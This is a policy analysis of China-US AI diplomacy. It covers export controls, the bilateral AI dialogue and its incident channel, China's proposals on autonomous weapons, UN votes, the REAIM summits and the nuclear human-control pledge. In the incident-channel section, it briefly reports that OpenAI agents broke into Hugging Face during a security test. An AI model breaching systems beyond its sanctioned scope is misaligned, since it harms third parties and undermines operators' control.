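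Washington defends its chip controls on the grounds that the same processors can train a chatbot or a military system. US officials do not trust assurances of civilian use, because Beijing encourages its companies to share technology with the armed forces. Fudan University's *Prospects for the AI agenda at the 2026 China-US summit in Beijing* (2026) reports that Chris McGuire, who worked on technology at the US National Security Council, accepts that safety talks help relations but wants tighter controls alongside them. The security argument became harder to make in December 2025, when Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers in return for a quarter of the revenue for the US government, since the payment does not reduce the military risk.

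Beijing then undermined its own complaint by hesitating to let the chips in. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute explains in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* that China's leading AI companies wanted the computing power, while security officials feared deeper dependence on American technology. The H200 sales were still stalled in May 2026. At least some people in the Chinese government, then, care less about access to American chips than about building a domestic industry that can do without them.

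China's own export controls test the foreign ministry's principles more directly. In April 2025 Beijing began requiring licences for exports of seven rare earth elements, which manufacturers need for magnets, electronics and some chipmaking equipment. That October the commerce ministry announced much wider rules. They covered some goods made abroad with small amounts of Chinese material and required case-by-case review of exports for advanced chips and for AI research with potential military uses. The reasoning behind these rules is very close to the American reasoning that the foreign ministry rejects.

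The two governments soon called a truce. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025) recorded a Chinese commitment to "effectively eliminate" current and proposed controls on rare earths and other critical minerals. This overstated what followed. DigiChina's contributors describe a suspension until November 2026. In May 2026, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic Deals with China* (2026) still listed shortages of yttrium, scandium and other minerals among US concerns. In September the two sides extended their truce to 10 January 2027.

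*China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, describes China's rare earth controls as a response to American tariffs, so China can argue that it was retaliating. The report also notes that the controls reduced supplies to other countries, which had imposed no such tariffs. The Global AI Governance Initiative condemns the disruption of AI supply chains and makes no exception for retaliation. China has a reasonable complaint about American conduct, but it has not shown that it would follow the rule it proposes when doing so is against its interests.

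The ministry also objects when other governments restrict Chinese AI. In early 2025 Italy's privacy regulator blocked the chatbot made by DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose cheap and capable model had just drawn worldwide attention. Australia banned it from government devices, and several South Korean ministries blocked access. On 6 February Guo Jiakun replied for the ministry that China had never required companies or individuals to collect or store data illegally and never would. He accused foreign governments of defining national security too broadly and politicising trade and technology.

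That reply did not address the main worry, which was that the Chinese state could lawfully demand users' data. According to its privacy policy, DeepSeek stored that data in China, where the law obliges organisations to assist the state's intelligence work. South Korea's regulator reported in April 2025 that DeepSeek had sent users' prompts to another Chinese company without their consent. Downloads resumed in South Korea after DeepSeek changed its practices, which suggests that the regulator's demands were ones a company could meet.

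The dispute over chips moved to rented computing power in November 2026. Overseas data centres had let Chinese laboratories use Nvidia chips without importing them. A new US rule requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*. The rule took effect on 19 November, the day that Xi met Trump in Shenzhen. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) describes fresh friction over chip restrictions in the background, but the official Chinese account of the meeting does not mention chips. In that account, Xi asks both sides to address each other's concerns on trade, which is much milder than the ministry's language at the UN.

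Specialists disagree about whether the controls make safety talks harder. Paul Triolo, a technology consultant quoted in Domino Theory's *How chip export controls might factor into the U.S.-China AI safety dialogue*, thinks that publicly linking Chinese progress to theft and loopholes will make technical discussions more difficult. Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, suggests that Washington consider loosening controls in exchange for a safety pact. The two governments have held talks since 2023 with the controls in place, but they have agreed on very little.

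### The official dialogue, 2023 to 2026

Xi and President Joe Biden agreed to begin government talks on AI when they met near San Francisco in November 2023. Their officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Yang Tao, who headed the foreign ministry's Department of North American and Oceanian Affairs, led the Chinese side, and Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American side.

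Each delegation explained its view of the risks of AI and how its government was handling them. The Americans raised the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese delegation said that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI and protested against US restrictions on China's AI industry. The two sides issued no joint statement and set no date for another meeting. Officials mentioned a second round when Sullivan visited Beijing that August, but it did not take place under Biden or, according to Fudan University, after Trump returned to office.

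Xi and Trump listed AI as an area for cooperation when they met in Busan, South Korea, in October 2025. By the following spring both governments had a more urgent reason to talk, because Anthropic had given a limited group of users access to Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities. Lee writes in the DigiChina collection that Chinese officials at first treated the model as hype or a pretext for restrictions, then began to worry that American companies would develop powerful cyber tools, deny them to China and leave Chinese networks exposed. According to Fudan University, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the two sides were considering three subjects: failures of advanced models, autonomous weapons that behave unpredictably, and attacks by terrorists or criminals using open models.

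Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. Guo Jiakun announced on 19 May that the leaders had agreed to hold a government dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The White House's list of results, published two days earlier, covered aircraft, beef, soybeans and rare earths but did not mention AI.

Preparations for the talks took up the summer. According to Asia Times (2026), commentators in China's state media argued that Washington wanted talks because it feared losing the AI race. Researchers at Tsinghua University were more critical of Beijing, writing that it had not publicly set out a clear agenda and had let the United States shape much of the agenda.

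The first session took place within trade talks that opened in New York on 20 September. Vice-Premier He Lifeng led the Chinese team and met Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) covered AI in a single sentence at the end. Four days later China's commerce ministry called the session the two countries' "first dialogue" on AI under the trade mechanism, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

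Xi was in Washington from 23 to 25 September. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the official Chinese list, with AI seventh. The governments agreed to establish the AI dialogue, hold the next exchange in November and set up a communication channel for AI incidents.

In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said that the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen would advance the AI dialogue and that he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). When Xi and Trump met there on 19 November, Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that they agreed to draw up an action plan for the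 relationship as a whole, but it mentions neither a session of the AI dialogue nor a date for one.

By early December there was no public sign that the November session had taken place. Officials may have met without announcing it, or discussed AI on the margins of the summit. But on the day of the Shenzhen meeting, the Chinese commerce ministry publicised a video conference that the new US-China Board of Trade had held six days earlier, so it would have been easy to announce an AI session too.

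### From the foreign ministry to the trade negotiators

According to China's Ministry of Commerce, He Lifeng and Bessent lead the new AI dialogue, which falls under the two countries' mechanism for economic and trade consultations. A foreign ministry department head had led the Chinese side in Geneva. On paper, the foreign ministry has lost its most important AI negotiation to officials who mainly handle tariffs.

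However, the United States also moved the lead from the White House and State Department to the Treasury. Reports that Bessent would run the talks appeared before Trump reached Beijing, so China may have chosen He Lifeng mainly because he was already Bessent's counterpart. Researchers at Fudan University also explain the choice by noting that the trade teams meet often and have kept a stable channel open. China also raised the rank of its representative from a department head to a vice-premier who sits on the party's Politburo.

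The foreign ministry has kept much of the work around the talks. It announced the agreement in May, issued the Chinese statement after the September summit and answered questions afterward. Wang Yi gave the fullest Chinese account of the leaders' discussion of AI. None of this shows who writes He Lifeng's instructions or whether diplomats from the arms control department attend his sessions. The move confirms that the ministry can lose the lead when AI becomes part of a larger bargain with Washington, but it is weak evidence about the ministry's influence at the UN or on military AI, where it still conducts the negotiations.

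Putting AI under trade also makes the dialogue depend on trade relations. CSIS's *Unpacking President Trump’s Visit to China* (2026) argues that Beijing wants to prevent new American tariffs and export controls, and the same negotiators can now discuss those controls and AI safety together, which may give each side more to offer. But a dispute over chips or rare earths could also stop the safety talks, and the trade truce expires in January.

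### Two accounts of the same agreement

The two governments use different names for the talks. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House calls them the Super Intelligence Dialogue, after Trump's preferred term for AI, and says both leaders agreed to use it. The Chinese text uses "AI" throughout. The two versions of the agreement are otherwise nearly identical, and both include the phrase about exchanging views on "risks and benefits".

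Beijing and Washington differ much more on whether the talks should be part of a wider system of international rules. On 28 September Guo Jiakun called dialogue with Washington an "important pathway" for AI that benefits everyone, and repeated that the UN should have the central role in governing AI (The Express Tribune, *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI*, 2026). Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, welcomed dialogue but insisted that it must not "drift toward global governance" (Stan, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, 2026).

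The leaders repeated this disagreement in Shenzhen. Xi said AI must always remain under human control. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026). After the September summit, he had said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. Bessent's speech was closer to Xi's position than to Trump's, since he wanted to keep "human judgment firmly in command". Both governments can endorse human control because neither has said what that control would require of a company.

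A Chinese expert quoted by the newsletter aisafetychina favours exchanges on incident reporting and testing methods, but says that China would not accept a passive role in review systems defined by the United States alone. She also wants the agenda limited to serious risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control, so that security does not become an excuse for restricting civilian AI and open models.

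### What the incident channel lacks

The communication channel is the most practical result of the 2026 talks, and the least explained. Stan reports that before the September summit the United States proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. The published agreement sets no threshold for alerts. As of mid-November, neither government had said who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). It is also unclear whether a government must report an incident, how quickly it must do so, or whether companies must tell their own government first.

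The threshold matters in cases like one from July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test. Washington could have treated the intrusion as a domestic matter because it began with an American company and reached another company's systems. But Chinese developers also use the platform, so Beijing might have wanted a warning. American officials would surely expect one if agents from a Chinese laboratory did the same.

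In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Sarah Godek and Karson Elmgren suggest the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement as a model for talks on AI. Under that agreement, American and Chinese officers meet to discuss safety at sea. Godek and Elmgren conclude that such talks last when they happen regularly, keep to a narrow subject and are useful to both sides. China still cancelled the maritime talks in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the US House of Representatives, visited Taiwan, and they did not resume until April 2024.

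## Military AI, from autonomous weapons to nuclear command

Most of the foreign ministry's negotiating on military AI concerns autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action. States have discussed them in Geneva for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new rule.

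### The 2021 position paper

China presented its first proposal for regulating military AI at the convention's review conference on 13 December 2021. Xinhua (2021) reported that Li Song, then China's disarmament ambassador, said no other country had submitted such a paper under the convention.

The Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Position Paper of the People's Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (2021) calls on states, especially major powers, to be "prudent and responsible" with military AI, not to seek absolute military advantage, and never to use AI to start a war or pursue hegemony. It says new weapons should comply with international humanitarian law, which limits how armies fight, and that humans should stay in control of them and bear final responsibility. China also wants states to train operators, regulate systems in tiers according to risk, and limit the spread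 of the technology. The last paragraph, on trade, repeats the ministry's usual objection to "overstretching the notion of national security".

The paper does not define an autonomous weapon, ban any weapon or propose a way to check what armies build. The Next Web's *China's new AI policy doesn't prevent it from building autonomous weapons* (2021) dismissed it as "gibberish" for that reason. That is too harsh, because humans can only suspend a weapon at any time if it has a working communication link and someone is watching it, and both requirements affect its design. But the paper only requires "efforts" to make suspension possible, and each government would judge its own efforts.

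China's armed forces use much the same language as its diplomats. Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative has a short clause urging prudence in military AI. After Xi announced it, the defence ministry's spokesperson, Wu Qian, promised to work with others to keep weapons under human control, according to Geopolitechs' *China's National Defense Ministry pledges to regulate military use of AI*. His statement shows that the military publicly accepts the diplomats' wording, but it is not evidence that the wording affects what the military buys.

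This history probably explains why the ministry's arms control department now also handles civilian AI. Its diplomats were negotiating on AI in Geneva before ChatGPT made it a subject for heads of government.

### Five conditions for a ban

In April 2018 China told the convention's expert group that it supported a ban on using fully autonomous lethal weapons. The ban would not have covered developing or producing them, so an army could have stockpiled them. That year China also proposed a narrow definition of such weapons, which listed five features.

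Four years later it used the same five features to separate "unacceptable" weapons from "acceptable" ones. According to China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022), an unacceptable weapon has all of these characteristics:

- **Lethality:** it carries enough explosive or other means to kill.
- **Autonomy:** no human intervenes or exercises control at any point while it carries out its task.
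- **Impossibility of termination:** nobody can stop it once it has started.
- **Indiscriminate killing:** it kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
- **Evolution:** it learns from its surroundings and expands its own abilities beyond what humans expected.

China suggested a legal instrument to prohibit unacceptable autonomous weapons, modelled on the protocol against blinding lasers in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Under its proposal, acceptable weapons could be highly autonomous, but they would have to comply with humanitarian law, and humans would always have to control them and be able to suspend them. Each country would choose its own measures for acceptable weapons.

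A loitering munition, a small armed drone that circles over an area until it finds something to attack, shows how little the ban would cover. One might search for enemy radars and dive on the first it detects without human approval, while its operator can still recall it by radio. Such a weapon is lethal and may operate without any human involvement once launched, but it fails the third condition because the operator can recall it, and that alone puts it outside the ban. Even without the radio, it would fail the fourth condition because it attacks only radars, and the fifth because its software does not rewrite itself in flight.

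*Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics*, from the Lieber Institute, a law centre at the US military academy at West Point, makes the same criticism, that a weapon lacking any one of the five traits would be allowed to be autonomous so long as human involvement is "appropriate". The fourth trait narrows the ban further, because humanitarian law already forbids indiscriminate attacks. A weapon with all five traits would already be illegal to use, and few commanders would want a weapon they could not aim or stop.

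China's two categories also leave a gap. If an enemy jams the munition's radio, the operator can no longer suspend it "at any time", as China requires of an acceptable weapon, but the munition still does not meet the conditions for an unacceptable one. The working paper does not explain what rules would apply in that case.

China gives two reasons for defining the banned weapons so narrowly. First, autonomy in one part of a weapon's operation, such as navigation or reconnaissance, does not necessarily make its effects indiscriminate, so a general prohibition could weaken legitimate defence and the peaceful use of the same technology. Second, a wider discussion would bring in more disagreements and make any result less likely. Both points have some force. Navies already rely on automatic guns to stop incoming missiles, and a carelessly written ban might cover them. But China could exempt such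 defences by name without requiring that a banned weapon be impossible to shut off and able to learn on its own.

When states debated the working paper in 2022, Canada objected that the emphasis on lethality could allow weapons that injure without killing, according to Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that monitors the talks. The dispute was still unresolved three years later. *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026) lists China, Israel, Russia and the United States among the few states that insisted on keeping the word "lethal" in the expert group's description. Most other states wanted to delete it, arguing that lethality depends on how an army uses a weapon.

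The general structure of China's position is less unusual. Bruun and colleagues found growing support for a two-tier approach, which would ban some autonomous weapons and restrict the rest. In the version they describe, the ban would cover every autonomous weapon that an army cannot use lawfully. Some states also want "meaningful human control", which implies that a person continues to make considered decisions about the use of force. China's test for acceptable weapons puts more weight on being able to interrupt an attack than on having someone examine the target beforehand.

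### Votes in the General Assembly

States frustrated by the consensus rule in Geneva have taken the subject to the UN General Assembly, where no country has a veto. Its First Committee, which deals with disarmament, votes on each text before the full Assembly does. The figures below are votes in favour, votes against and abstentions, in that order.

| Resolution | First Committee | Full Assembly | China's vote |
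|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons, 2023 | 164–5–8 | 152–4–11 | Abstained |
| Autonomous weapons, 2024 | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 | In favour |
| Autonomous weapons, 2025 | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 | Not against |
| Autonomous weapons, 2026 | 163–5–9 | Committee stage only | Not against |
| Military AI, 2024 | 165–2–6 | 159–2–5 | In favour |
| AI in nuclear command, 2025 | 115–8–44 | 118–9–44 | Not confirmed |

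The United States, Russia, Belarus, North Korea and Israel cast the five opposing votes on 29 October 2026 (Løvold, 2026, *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*). China therefore either voted yes or abstained, as it did in 2025.

The difference mattered more in 2026 than earlier because the text had become more demanding. The 2024 resolution only set up informal consultations in New York. According to Human Rights Watch (2024), it did not order treaty negotiations because a few states, notably the United States, vigorously opposed them. China could vote for it and give up almost nothing. The 2026 text called on the Geneva convention to "advance to negotiations".

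China explains its caution in terms of forum and timing. In a statement in October 2025, its Ministry of Foreign Affairs called the Geneva convention the most appropriate forum and supported negotiating a binding instrument "when the conditions are mature". Most states also still preferred Geneva in 2025. The condition on timing allows Beijing to favour a treaty in principle while deciding for itself when talks should start.

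The resolution on military AI covers much more than weapons, including software that helps commanders plan or analyse intelligence. It affirmed that international law applies to these systems and asked governments for their views. China replied in April 2025 with a Ministry of Foreign Affairs paper, *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security*, which again called for dialogue and an "open, fair and efficient" framework. Later that year the Assembly agreed to hold informal exchanges on the subject in 2026.

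### The review conference of November 2026

The convention's next review conference, from 16 to 20 November 2026, tested how far China would go. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted states to negotiate a treaty within a year. Elmer Schialer of Peru, who chaired the relevant committee, proposed a slower timetable of 15 days of negotiation in each of the next two years, with a draft protocol by 2028.

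A clear majority backed Schialer's plan early in the week, according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026), an article in a newsletter published by Lex International, which campaigns for such rules. By Thursday evening, all the operative parts were in square brackets, which mark disagreement in a diplomatic draft. Supporters of a treaty then made a series of concessions, first accepting that parts of the instrument might not be binding. At about two on Saturday morning they proposed to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions", but Russia reportedly objected to both "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". An hour and a half later, "negotiate" had been changed to "elaborate" and "prohibitions and restrictions" had been removed.

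The conference therefore ordered two more years of work on an instrument without deciding whether it would be legally binding. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement", according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), though she conceded that the glass might be half empty. Campaigners said states had merely postponed the decision.

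Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarises a *Guardian* report, lists China and Iran among the states that expressed support for a new protocol or openness to one, so China was not one of the main obstacles. Russia blocked the agenda on the first day, and diplomats accused it of deliberately wasting time. The United States was reluctant to accept binding rules, but the same diplomats said it looked for wording that everyone could accept.

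China's position was better than either of theirs for supporters of a treaty. It was also easy to hold. Russia was certain to object, so China could express willingness without discussing which of its own weapons a protocol might cover. China had also not joined a September 2025 statement in which 42 parties said they were ready to negotiate, even though the statement left open whether the result would be binding. By 2028 it will be clearer whether China will accept a ban on weapons that do not meet all five of its conditions.

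### Summits outside the UN

The Netherlands and South Korea began a series of summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain, known as REAIM. Unlike the Geneva talks, the summits cover all military uses of AI, and governments choose whether to endorse the results.

At the first summit, in The Hague in February 2023, China and the United States both endorsed a general call to action. China sent a delegation to the second, in Seoul in September 2024, but did not join the roughly 60 countries that endorsed its Blueprint for Action. The third took place in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, five months later than planned. Only 35 of the roughly 85 countries attending supported its more detailed list of principles, and neither China nor the United States did.

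| Summit | Result | China | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague, 2023 | Call to action | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| Seoul, 2024 | Blueprint for Action | Declined | Endorsed |
| A Coruña, 2026 | Pathways to Action | Declined | Declined |

After Seoul, the foreign ministry said that China remained open to cooperation, but it did not identify any wording in the blueprint that it could not accept. China had endorsed a general text the year before, then held back when other governments added detail. The same had happened at the safety summit in Seoul that May.

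China also declined to join the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched at the Hague summit. More than 50 countries have endorsed this non-binding text. They pledge to review new weapons for legality, test them, train their users and keep the ability to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. China's 2021 paper includes much of this too, so the content probably does not fully explain why China declined.

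American authorship of the declaration probably mattered more. The United States drafted it outside the UN and invited others to sign, four months after imposing the chip controls of October 2022. By joining, China would have accepted American leadership on rules for military technology that the controls were meant to keep from it. China's decision not to join is also consistent with the ministry's preference for the UN, but China did endorse the call to action in The Hague, which also came from outside the UN.

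### Human control over nuclear weapons

China made its most specific commitment on military AI on 16 November 2024, when Xi Jinping and US President Joe Biden met in Lima, Peru, and affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Both governments included the point in their accounts of the meeting. The leaders also agreed that countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly, wording China had used since 2021.

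The United States, Britain and France had each committed to human control over nuclear weapons by 2022. In May 2024 a State Department official publicly urged China and Russia to do the same. The Lima statement was a real diplomatic result because China had not previously made this commitment with the United States.

The statement covers only the decision to use a nuclear weapon, not the use of AI in early-warning systems, satellite image analysis or software that recommends a response. If such a system wrongly reported an incoming attack, a president with a few minutes to respond would still make the decision, and both governments could say they had kept their word. The leaders also did not define "human control".

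They also provided no means of verification. Inspectors can count missiles, but to learn how a state's command system uses AI they would need access to some of its most secret computers, which neither country is likely to allow. The commitment is credible mainly because it suits both sides. Few leaders would want a machine to be able to start a nuclear war without them, and China's are especially unlikely to, because the party keeps the armed forces under close central control. China therefore gave up little by agreeing to the commitment.

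Xi and Donald Trump have not publicly reaffirmed the Lima statement. Their governments' AI agreement of September 2026 did not mention nuclear weapons. During the review conference that November, US delegates said the two leaders had discussed human control over autonomous weapons that week, according to Bot Mutiny, but that subject is separate from the Lima statement's commitment on nuclear weapons.

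### What unofficial talks contributed

Scholars and former officials from the two countries had discussed these questions for five years before Lima. Participants in these meetings, known as track-two dialogues, do not speak for their governments, so they can try out ideas that diplomats cannot yet propose. The best-known series on military AI began in 2019 between the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington, and a centre at Tsinghua University led by Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister.

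The participants worked through scenarios, compared how each side used terms such as "human control", and discussed which targets AI-enabled weapons should never attack. Comparing terms was useful because two governments cannot keep a promise about autonomous weapons if one means any weapon that picks its own target and the other means only a weapon that nobody can stop. The talks continued when official military contacts broke down in August 2022.

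It is harder to show that the unofficial talks changed policy. Fu Ying's career suggests that Chinese participants could bring ideas to serving officials, and the Lima statement dealt with a danger that both groups of experts had studied. But American officials had also asked Beijing directly for the nuclear commitment, using wording that Western governments had already adopted, so China could have reached the same position without them. No public record shows who proposed the sentence in Beijing or why Xi accepted it.
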